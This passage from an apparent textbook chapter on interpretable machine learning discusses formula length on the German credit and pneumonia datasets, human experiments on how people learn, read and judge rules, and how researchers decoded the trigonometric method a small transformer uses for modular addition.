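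The two formulas also differ in how much they reduce description length. Without a formula, we can record the 1,000 loan outcomes by listing the 300 bad risks as exceptions to "everyone is good", which takes about 876 bits in a code that ignores their order. If the formula is wrong about 270 people, listing those takes about 836 bits. Writing down the formula takes roughly 30 more: two for each symbol, to say whether it is an attribute or one of the connectives, and about six more to name each attribute. The loan formula has only six symbols, fewer than the tumour formula, but it reduces the total only from 876 bits to 866, or about 1%. The same calculation for the tumours reduces the total from about 633 bits to 212.

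The formula is also a poor tool for a bank. Of the 1,000 people, 274 have the account code that the formula treats as a negative balance, and 135 of them were bad risks. Since the formula can only reject people with that code, it misses at least 165 of the 300 bad risks. In the dataset's cost table, accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. By that table, the formula costs at least 825 units (165 × 5), while rejecting everybody costs 700. However, Jaakkola and colleagues had the solver minimise the number of errors, and a search that used the costs would have produced a different formula.

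### What the loan records mean

The words in the formula may be wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data, warns of "severe errors" in the coding of the version that Jaakkola and colleagues used. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that the codes for foreign workers were reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appeared to be German.

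The account codes also seem to be wrong. The old code table lists overdrawn accounts first and "no checking account" last. The corrected table lists "no checking account" first, overdrawn accounts second and well-funded accounts last. If the codes refer to the same people in both versions, the people in the formula had no checking account, rather than an overdrawn one.

The outcomes support the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), which uses the old labels, reports that 88.3% of people labelled as having no checking account were good risks, as one would expect of customers with plenty of money in the bank. A wrong label doesn't affect the formula's accuracy or length, because a computer uses only the codes. It affects only people who read the formula, such as Maria, who would be trying to pay off her overdraft for nothing.

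Jaakkola and colleagues also describe the formula as predicting whether a loan will be granted. But the records cover only loans that the bank made between 1973 and 1975, not applications it turned down, and the outcome is whether the borrower kept to the contract. If the bank's staff lent to overdrawn managers only when they had some other reason to trust them, the overdrawn managers in the records would repay well, but a bank that lent to every overdrawn manager would have worse results. Nobody can tell from the records whether this happened, though in the pneumonia case researchers worked out what the staff had done.

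### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes one of its datasets.

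Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy would be a bad measure because about 11% of the patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would be right about 89% of the time.

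Another program in the project learned rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was concise and true of the records. Hospitals considered these patients at such high risk that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

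Acting on the rule would be a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 20% would die if their doctors sent them home, and 11% of other patients die under ordinary care. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 6% risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 200 of every 1,000 patients with asthma die instead of 60.

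The model's prediction was correct for patients treated as hospitals had treated them in the past, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to a patient who stayed at home. The rule fails on explanatory adequacy, which is how well a solution captures why its predicted outcomes occur. It includes asthma, which raised patients' risk, but omits the treatment that lowered it.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because doctors had treated those patients the same way. If anything, removing the rule would have lowered the model's score.

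The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received especially careful treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one number.

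### Finding and editing the pattern

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible kind of readable model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in the dataset and tested it on the other 4,352. Each record has 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. For each feature, the model has a graph that shows how much each value raises or lowers the patient's risk score. The program also added ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, each shown as a coloured map, so the complete model is a sum of 56 terms.

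A total score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, which is close to the average. Being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27, which brings an otherwise average patient's risk to 7.8%, while being 86 raises the score by about 0.35 and brings the risk to 13.6%. A reader can follow any prediction this way, although working through all 56 terms takes patience.

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for hospital readmissions |
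|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Graphs for single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Graphs plus pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models, usually decision trees, and are hard to read. The readable model with pairs beat both on pneumonia. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the best readable model.

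The asthma graph again showed lower risk for patients who had asthma. An expert can repair this by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average prediction. Redrawing is harder because someone has to decide how much asthma should raise the risk. That number can't be estimated from the records if hardly any patients with asthma stayed at home, so it must come from medical knowledge.

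Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be a less reliable fix. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs change when features are added or removed, because the features are correlated. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also in the records, and the retrained model could attribute part of the pattern to either.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspect the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, reports that nobody noticed the problem with chest pain in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. The rules were easy to read but less informative than a longer model with 56 terms. They led the project's researchers to only one bad pattern, and the longer model revealed the others.

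Other graphs showed oddities in the data. The risk hardly varied for heart rates between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered all such rates as zero, meaning normal. The graph for age had a small jump at 67, which might reflect changes in health insurance after retirement, and another at 86, which might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues don't claim to know the causes, and say that their models rest on correlation and are useful for raising questions that need further investigation.

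This claim is sensible, but it relies heavily on the reader. The asthma graph looks suspicious only to somebody who knows that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, credit careful inspection with revealing the error, but experiments are needed to test whether ordinary readers would spot such an error.

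### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

The pneumonia results in Caruana and colleagues' 2015 paper count against the common view that developers must often trade accuracy for readability. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges, such as ages 55 to 63. When the researchers gave their own model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. This suggests that much of its advantage over logistic regression came from learning smoother and more exact curves, which people can still look at.

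In their second case, the researchers used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The resulting model had over 4,000 terms and was almost exactly as accurate as LogitBoost, but only part of it is readable in practice, because nobody will read 4,000 graphs. The researchers therefore showed, for each of three patients, the six terms that contributed most to the risk. A doctor can make sense of such a list, but a pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among the other terms for years, especially as it lowers the risk and so would not appear among the terms that raise it most.

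Rudin, who objects to explaining opaque models after the fact, has a general argument against the trade-off. When data are limited and noisy, many different models usually predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If the set is large, she argues, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

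The pneumonia table and the loan data both fit this rather well. In the pneumonia table, five quite different models score between 0.843 and 0.858. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations*, a set of slides by Jaakkola and colleagues, describes a second method, which picks a handful of attributes and computes the best formula from them. On the loan data, that formula and two opaque methods were all between 74% and 76% accurate.

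Her conclusion is still only probable, because a large collection of good models may not contain a short one. With parity, for example, every short list of conditions does little better than guessing. Researchers can only learn how often readable models exist by trying to find them.

Some of the trials are less convincing than they look. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, the slides report 85% accuracy for a three-attribute formula, 77% for random forests and 62% for XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. But 123 of the patients survived, so always predicting survival would be right 79% of the time. Both opaque methods did worse than that, so something had gone wrong with them, and the formula's lead over them is weak evidence in its favor.

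Rudin's argument also implies that a readable model may not show how the world works. If a hundred models predict equally well but base their predictions on different factors, being readable doesn't make one of them the true account. That needn't be a problem for a bank that only has to explain its own decisions, but a scientist who wants to know why people default has to rule out the other ninety-nine.

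INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, published by 2023, describes a study of nearly 100 benchmark datasets. In almost 70% of them, the researchers could use a simple model, such as a few rules or a small tree, without losing accuracy. In the rest, the opaque models presumably did better. The article recommends building a simple model first and keeping it unless the opaque one is clearly more accurate. This is good advice because nobody knows in advance whether a simple model will be as accurate on a new problem.

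The 70% figure applies to data like that in those benchmarks. According to the article, opaque models may be better for images, audio and video, and are sometimes the only feasible option, for instance in generative AI. The readable models in this section all use named columns, such as "age" or "asthma". A photograph is a grid of pixels, so a short rule about individual pixels would be useless.

Benchmarks also stay in use for a long time. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) still builds on the German loan records, and notes that only two datasets are more popular in research on algorithmic fairness. It uses the records to check whether data about people match how they describe themselves, and considers the records' age and the oversampling of bad loans more serious drawbacks for credit scoring than for this purpose. Comparing error rates on such data can show that a readable model predicts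 the recorded outcomes as well as an opaque one, but not that the labels people read are right.

### A short reason for every decision

Recent work has tried to define exactly which models are readable, so that programs can search among them for accurate ones. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, in *Interpretable DNFs* (2025), define a model as interpretable if every decision has a short reason. A reason is short if it consists of at most *k* facts about the case, for a given *k*, and those facts guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are.

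The loan formula meets it for *k* = 3. A single fact, such as wanting a short loan, guarantees a good rating. A bad rating requires three facts: a negative balance, a long loan and no management-level job.

A disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a set of lists of conditions, like the 512 lists that described parity. Cooper and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no model meets their standard exactly when its "yes" cases and its "no" cases can each be written as a DNF with at most *k* conditions in each list. A decision tree with at most *k* questions on each path always meets the standard, because the answers along a path are the reason for the decision.

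Some models that qualify are not small trees. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has

- a steady job and low debts,
- a steady job and a guarantor, or
- a guarantor and a house.

Two facts are always enough to explain an approval. They are also enough to explain a refusal, because every refused applicant has no steady job and no guarantor, no steady job and no house, or high debts and no guarantor. But a decision tree that checks only two facts per applicant can't make these decisions, because it can use at most three different facts in total and the bank's rule depends on four. Cooper and colleagues call rules built on this pattern nested *k*-DNFs, and report that they compete well with decision trees in accuracy. This adds to the choice of readable models, but the comparison with trees doesn't show how much accuracy either loses against an opaque model.

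They also prove that short reasons limit the size of the whole model. If every decision has a reason of at most *k* facts, then *k*ᵏ lists are enough to cover all the "yes" cases, and as many again cover the "no" cases, however many attributes the data contain. For *k* = 3, that is 27 of each. But the limit rises very fast with *k*. The INSEAD article claims that people can cope with up to about seven rules. With seven facts per reason, a model could need 823,543 lists for the "yes" cases alone, too many for anyone to read, even though each applicant would get a short reason.

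The definition excludes many models that other researchers call readable. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model that adds up weighted inputs may need a large share of them to guarantee a decision, because the rest could together change it. The same is true of the 56-term pneumonia model once a hospital uses its scores to decide whom to admit. Experts were able to find the asthma pattern in its graphs, but the model would probably fail this test unless *k* were large. A rule that sent every pneumonia patient with asthma home would pass easily, because asthma alone would guarantee the decision.

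## What people do with short and long explanations

Researchers who limit a reason to *k* facts, or a model to about seven rules, assume that people find short explanations easier. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller famously argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but one item can combine several symbols. Lage and colleagues repeat the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine items to somebody who reads it letter by letter and three to somebody who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Researchers can't tell how much a reader will take in by counting symbols, so they have to run experiments.

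### Learning a rule from examples

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman asked whether the length of a rule's shortest formula predicts how hard the rule is for people to learn. His participants looked at pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number, each with two possible values. A rule about these features defined each "species". Feldman measured a rule's length by counting the mentions of features in its shortest formula. "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is 4.

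Feldman tested all 41 types of rule that use three or four features to separate a species of two, three or four amoebas from the rest. He sorted the rules into six families by the number of features and the number of amoebas in the species, and each of his 215 participants worked on one family. The screen showed all the possible amoebas together for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the upper half and the others below. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species.

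People made more mistakes as the formula got longer. They also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples" than when the larger group was. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in scores. Within single families, length alone explained 37% to 98%, but some families contain only three types of rule, and a straight line can easily fit three points by chance. Feldman acknowledges that unknown factors or strategies must account for the rest, especially for rules with four features.

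The effect of the label counts against equating difficulty with length, because a rule and its opposite have formulas of the same length. Feldman uses this effect to explain an old finding that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. Both mention two features, but "large and dark" covers one of the four combinations of size and shading, while "large or dark" covers three.

Feldman measured a rule's length by writing it with "and", "or" and "not" and counting the mentions of features. One of his rules with three features is a version of parity, in which an amoeba belongs if it has an even number of certain features. Its formula takes ten mentions. If parity were a basic operation, the formula would take only three, and the rule would count as one of the simplest of the six in its family. But people found it the hardest of the six in a 1961 experiment that Feldman builds on. So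 his vocabulary seems to match what people notice better than one that includes parity.

A parity rule is easy to follow once somebody states it, but hard to discover by looking at eight amoebas for 20 seconds. Feldman's participants never read a formula, so his results are good evidence about which rules people can find in examples, but much weaker evidence about which written explanations they can use.

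In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but noted that it covers a restricted kind of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, then tested categories that varied along two dimensions, some regular and some very irregular. They report that description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them.

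Lage and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo for the finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. A single illness that accounts for two symptoms is often both, so someone who prefers that explanation may care about either quality. Only cases in which the simpler explanation is less likely can show which quality matters more.

### Rules that are simpler than the true one

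People also lean towards short rules when they invent their own, which often leads to mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

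The researchers started from the answers of over 1,700 people and kept 6,261 different wrong ones that seemed to come from a mistaken idea rather than a slip. For nearly every puzzle, they had a program that carries out the correct rule. A language model proposed changes to a few lines of this program, and a computer ran each changed version and kept it only if it produced exactly the person's wrong answer. This method reproduced 49% of the wrong attempts. For puzzles with correct programs written by people, the programs that reproduced wrong answers had 19.1% fewer lines on average than the correct ones.

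That figure would prove little by itself, because the procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it. An edit can replace a line but not add one, and the computer then deletes every line that no longer affects the result.

To measure how much of the shortening comes from the procedure itself, LeGris and colleagues ran it again on the same correct programs, but asked for versions that produce the correct answer instead of a wrong one. These versions can also be shorter than the original, because they only have to work on one grid. They were 5.2% shorter on average, which leaves about 14 percentage points that the procedure's built-in bias doesn't explain. For a second set of puzzles, where an AI model had written most of the correct programs, the new versions were 24.3% shorter for wrong answers and 2.7% shorter for the control.

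The control leaves some doubt because the original program already gives the correct answer without any change, whereas a wrong answer always requires an edit that breaks something. An easy way to break a program is to replace a calculation with a fixed value, which makes all the lines of that calculation redundant. The researchers could check this by running the procedure on wrong answers that nobody gave. The procedure also can't represent a rule more complicated than the correct one, and such rules may explain some of the wrong answers it failed to reproduce.

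If the programs are a fair picture of what people had in mind, the preference is for a short rule and not for a short description of the evidence. Only 22.6% of the reproduced attempts had programs that fitted even one of the examples on the screen. In a two-part code, a rule that fits none of the examples saves nothing, because every example becomes an exception. (In 1.7% of attempts the program fitted all the examples, so the person's rule was arguably as good as the official one.)

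AI models made similar mistakes. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the programs for wrong answers were 29.3% shorter than the controls when the model reasoned little before answering, and 18.6% shorter when it reasoned a lot. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough when finding a better one would take more effort.

People who explain these puzzles to each other use more words than the procedure alone requires. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021), some of the 323 participants described a puzzle's rule in words, and others tried to solve the puzzle from the description without seeing the examples. At least one description worked for 88% of 400 puzzles. The researchers labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions. About equal numbers of phrases stated the steps, identified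 the relevant ideas, and let readers check their work.

This suggests that useful explanations contain much that a program wouldn't need. But participants filled in a form with a separate section for what the reader should expect to see, which prompted some of the extra phrases. Acquaviva and colleagues also didn't test whether the descriptions would have failed without those phrases.

### Following written rules

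Lage and colleagues gave people ready-made rules and varied their form. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed a practice test and spent no more than five minutes on any question. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, one rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding in sunny weather, wants either spices or both vegetables and grains.

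Each participant did three tasks. In the simulation task, they chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked a suggestion. In the counterfactual task, they said whether the verdict on a suggestion would change if one fact about the alien were different. The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Range tested | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
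|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2 or 5 items | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2 to 5 appearances | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Giving new concepts a name instead of spelling them out | Named or spelled out | 13.0 | 7.9 |

The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both versions, but the effect of repetition was not significant in either. Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and items had a significant effect only in the food version, but the *p*-values in their table suggest that it had one only in the medical version.

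Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 24 seconds, while increasing the number of lines from two to ten added only eight or nine. Parsimony measures that count only lines or conditions would not capture this difference.

Both studies found that people coped better with one longer line than with a definition and a shorter line, which surprised the researchers. In an example from the earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the rules call an alien "windy" if it is "checking the news or coughing". The name makes later lines shorter, but readers have to look up what it means. In the later study, though, each named concept appeared in only two places, so the name had little chance to save readers effort. A name would presumably help readers with parity, where naming an intermediate result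 saves thousands of conditions.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people slowed down instead of making mistakes. But with so many tests, a result counted as significant only if its *p*-value was below about 0.0008. When each recommendation grew from two items to five, the odds of a right answer fell by roughly a third in both versions. This drop missed the threshold but may be a real, modest effect.

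The type of question mattered much more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than simulation questions, and the odds of a right answer were at least four times lower. Simulation is therefore a fairly easy test if understanding means knowing what would have happened had things been different. Lage and colleagues still recommend it for comparing designs, because the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three tasks and simulation is cheaper to run.

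### Predicting prices and catching mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied two different skills, applying rules correctly and noticing when they give a bad answer. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that adds up weighted features.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people formed five groups of about 250. Two groups had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and two had a model that used eight features. Only one group in each pair could see the model's formula. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and both models gave the same rounded price every time, so the groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

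After practising on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's price estimate, saw it, and then gave their own. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what price the model would predict. The eight-feature formula described the model exactly and completely, but in an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw it were the worst at guessing, behind even those who saw no formula.

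People who saw the short, two-feature formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and no formula. The model's estimates were more accurate than people's own, so following it would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments.

On the two odd apartments, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake. A second experiment with prices closer to the American median gave similar results. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with a formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

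Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them too much to attend to. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, but in the fourth, people also learned from the note which prices to doubt. A hint that strong might bring any group up to the same level, whatever the reason it had done worse.

These results apply only indirectly to the asthma rule. The participants were laypeople who had to notice an unusual apartment, while a doctor looking at the asthma graph has to notice a fault in the model itself and has the medical knowledge to do so. Doctors might still notice that fault even if laypeople miss an unusual apartment. But the experiments do show that developers can't assume a visible formula, even a short one, will help people catch mistakes.

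### Which rules seem plausible

An explanation also has to convince people, and many researchers assume that short rules are more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes plausibility from comprehensibility. It defines a rule as more plausible than another if people are more likely to accept it, and more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

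Researchers tested plausibility by showing people pairs of rules, usually a short one and a long one, that covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule says a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule says it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

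A correlation above zero in the table means people tended to prefer longer rules. The last column gives the result for new participants who had first shown that they understood the logical meaning of "and".

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility | Correlation after the check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
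| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In the first experiment, people did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four topics. They preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms, and the correlations between rule length and preference for the other two topics were too close to zero to mean much.

The researchers added the check because people often misread "and". Somebody who "invited friends and colleagues" probably invited some people who were only friends and others who were only colleagues. A reader who takes "and" this way may think an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when the rule then covers fewer or the same number. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared after the check, so this mistake may have caused the preference. But the check also screened out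 more people (31% failed the entry quiz, against 11% before), so the second group may have been more careful in other ways.

The preference for long mushroom rules remained after the check, but it is based on only ten pairs. The analysis treats all 250 judgments as independent, although 25 people judged each pair. Ten other pairs might also have given quite a different result. The study is therefore better evidence against a general preference for short rules than for a preference for long ones.

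Long rules may appeal to people because extra details make a story more typical. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss an experiment about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. In it, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the same way, a rule that lists several typical signs of an edible mushroom may seem more convincing than a rule that lists one.

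People also have good reasons to want more detail. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to recognise elephants, but somebody who has never seen one learns more from a description that adds the size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. In a 1993 study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed all the evidence for and against.

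Prior knowledge also seems to matter. In another study they cite, 100 students found larger models more understandable when they knew the subject and smaller models more understandable when they did not. If so, no single target length will suit both doctors and patients.

For the film rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues also told some participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. These participants favoured rules with a higher success rate (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect on their preferences. One rule was right for 518 of the 995 films it covered (52%), and another for 29 of 55 (53%). That difference could easily be due to chance, since the second rule covers so few films, but participants apparently treated such differences as real.

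### The feeling of understanding

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work much better than they do. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises it, people feel sure they know how a bicycle or a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses.

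People can also overestimate how well they understand an AI model after reading explanations of it. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a model after reading such explanations, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently lower how they rate their own understanding once they have to apply it.

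The survey also mentions a study with the opposite pattern. Explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's performance but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood the model. A researcher who had only asked people how well they felt they understood it would have missed the improvement.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) measured both how satisfied people were with explanations and how well they did on tests. It compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. One scenario concerned Social Security, which its users knew little about. People were satisfied with the placebic explanations, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test performance. Test performance was a better measure than satisfaction of which explanations helped.

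Placebic explanations are also a problem for conciseness scores, because an empty reason such as "You did not meet our criteria" is very short. Longer explanations are no safeguard. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may only make people trust a system more.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, cites a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. Most of the experiments with written explanations recruited members of the public online, so their satisfaction ratings call for particular caution.

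### Which outcomes length predicts

The length of an explanation is a fairly good guide to how quickly people read it, provided that researchers count the right things. The alien experiments suggest comparing different counts by how much reading time each adds. A new concept took readers five to six times as long as an extra line, so a designer who cares about reading time could penalise concepts five or six times as heavily during training. Those weights come from one kind of rule and one kind of reader, but they are less arbitrary than a guess.

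Longer explanations seem to make people less accurate at simulating a model mainly when they have to use the whole explanation for every case. Eight features made the apartment model harder to predict than two when people could see its formula, but ten lines of alien rules did not make people significantly less accurate than two. This is probably because a reader of the rules could find the line that applied and ignore the rest, while a reader of the eight-feature formula had to multiply and add eight numbers to get an exact price. If this explanation is right, the longest path through a decision tree should matter more for simulation than the total number of nodes, because a reader follows only one path at a time.

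How much people like an explanation depends on what the researchers ask. Participants rated the longer alien rules as harder to use, by about 0.05 points per line and about 0.2 points per new concept on a five-point scale. But they were paid a fixed $3, so spending longer on a question also lowered their hourly pay. When Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rule was more plausible, shorter rules had no advantage.

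Shortness also doesn't seem to help people catch a model's mistakes. People who saw a formula were worse at this than people who saw none, and adding a note, which gave them more to read, removed the disadvantage.

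## Small neural networks whose method of addition was worked out

The participants in those experiments read rules that somebody had already written down. A trained neural network comes with no written rule, so researchers have to find one in its weights. They have done this most thoroughly for small networks that do modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### A table that a network can memorise

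Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The result is the ordinary sum, minus 113 if that sum is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the result is 130 − 113 = 17.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits in a sentence, so the task is a good test of whether a network has learned something like the table or the rule. Researchers can also check the network on every possible input, which they can't do for a network that takes X-rays as input.

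A network can learn both, one after the other. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that small networks trained on tasks of this kind can go from random guessing to perfect accuracy on new cases long after they have fitted their training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the remaining pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

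This network itself is not concise. By the sizes Nanda and colleagues give, it has about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up more than 80 times as much space as the complete table, so the network had plenty of room to memorise every entry.

### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues worked out the following method from the weights:

1. Place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle.
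2. Combine the cosines and sines of the two numbers to get the cosine and sine of the sum of their angles.
3. Give each of the 113 possible answers a score, which is highest for the answer at that angle.
4. Do this for several circles, add up the scores, and output the answer with the highest total.

On the simplest circle, each number is 1/113 of a full turn (about 3.2 degrees) further around than the one before. The number 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

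The network gets there with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 50, the cosine is −0.935 and the sine is 0.354. For 80, they are −0.261 and −0.965. The first identity gives (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965), or about 0.59, and the second gives about 0.81. These are the cosine and sine of 54.2 degrees, which is the angle for 17. A candidate answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so 17 scores 1.

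16 and 18 score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose either of them. Other circles separate neighbouring numbers better. On a circle with frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the last, and 16 and 18 score only 0.712. But 9 and 25 score 0.998 on this circle, because eight steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn. Every frequency has a near tie like this, but with different numbers, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the correct answer from the others. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The last column of the table gives the sum of their scores, weighted equally.

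| Candidate answer to 50 + 80 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 14 | Sum of the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No other wrong answer scores higher than 1 and 33, so the right answer now has a comfortable lead.

### Evidence that the network uses this method

The rule "add, and subtract 113 if necessary" also matches the network's outputs, but it doesn't explain how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore needed evidence from inside the network.

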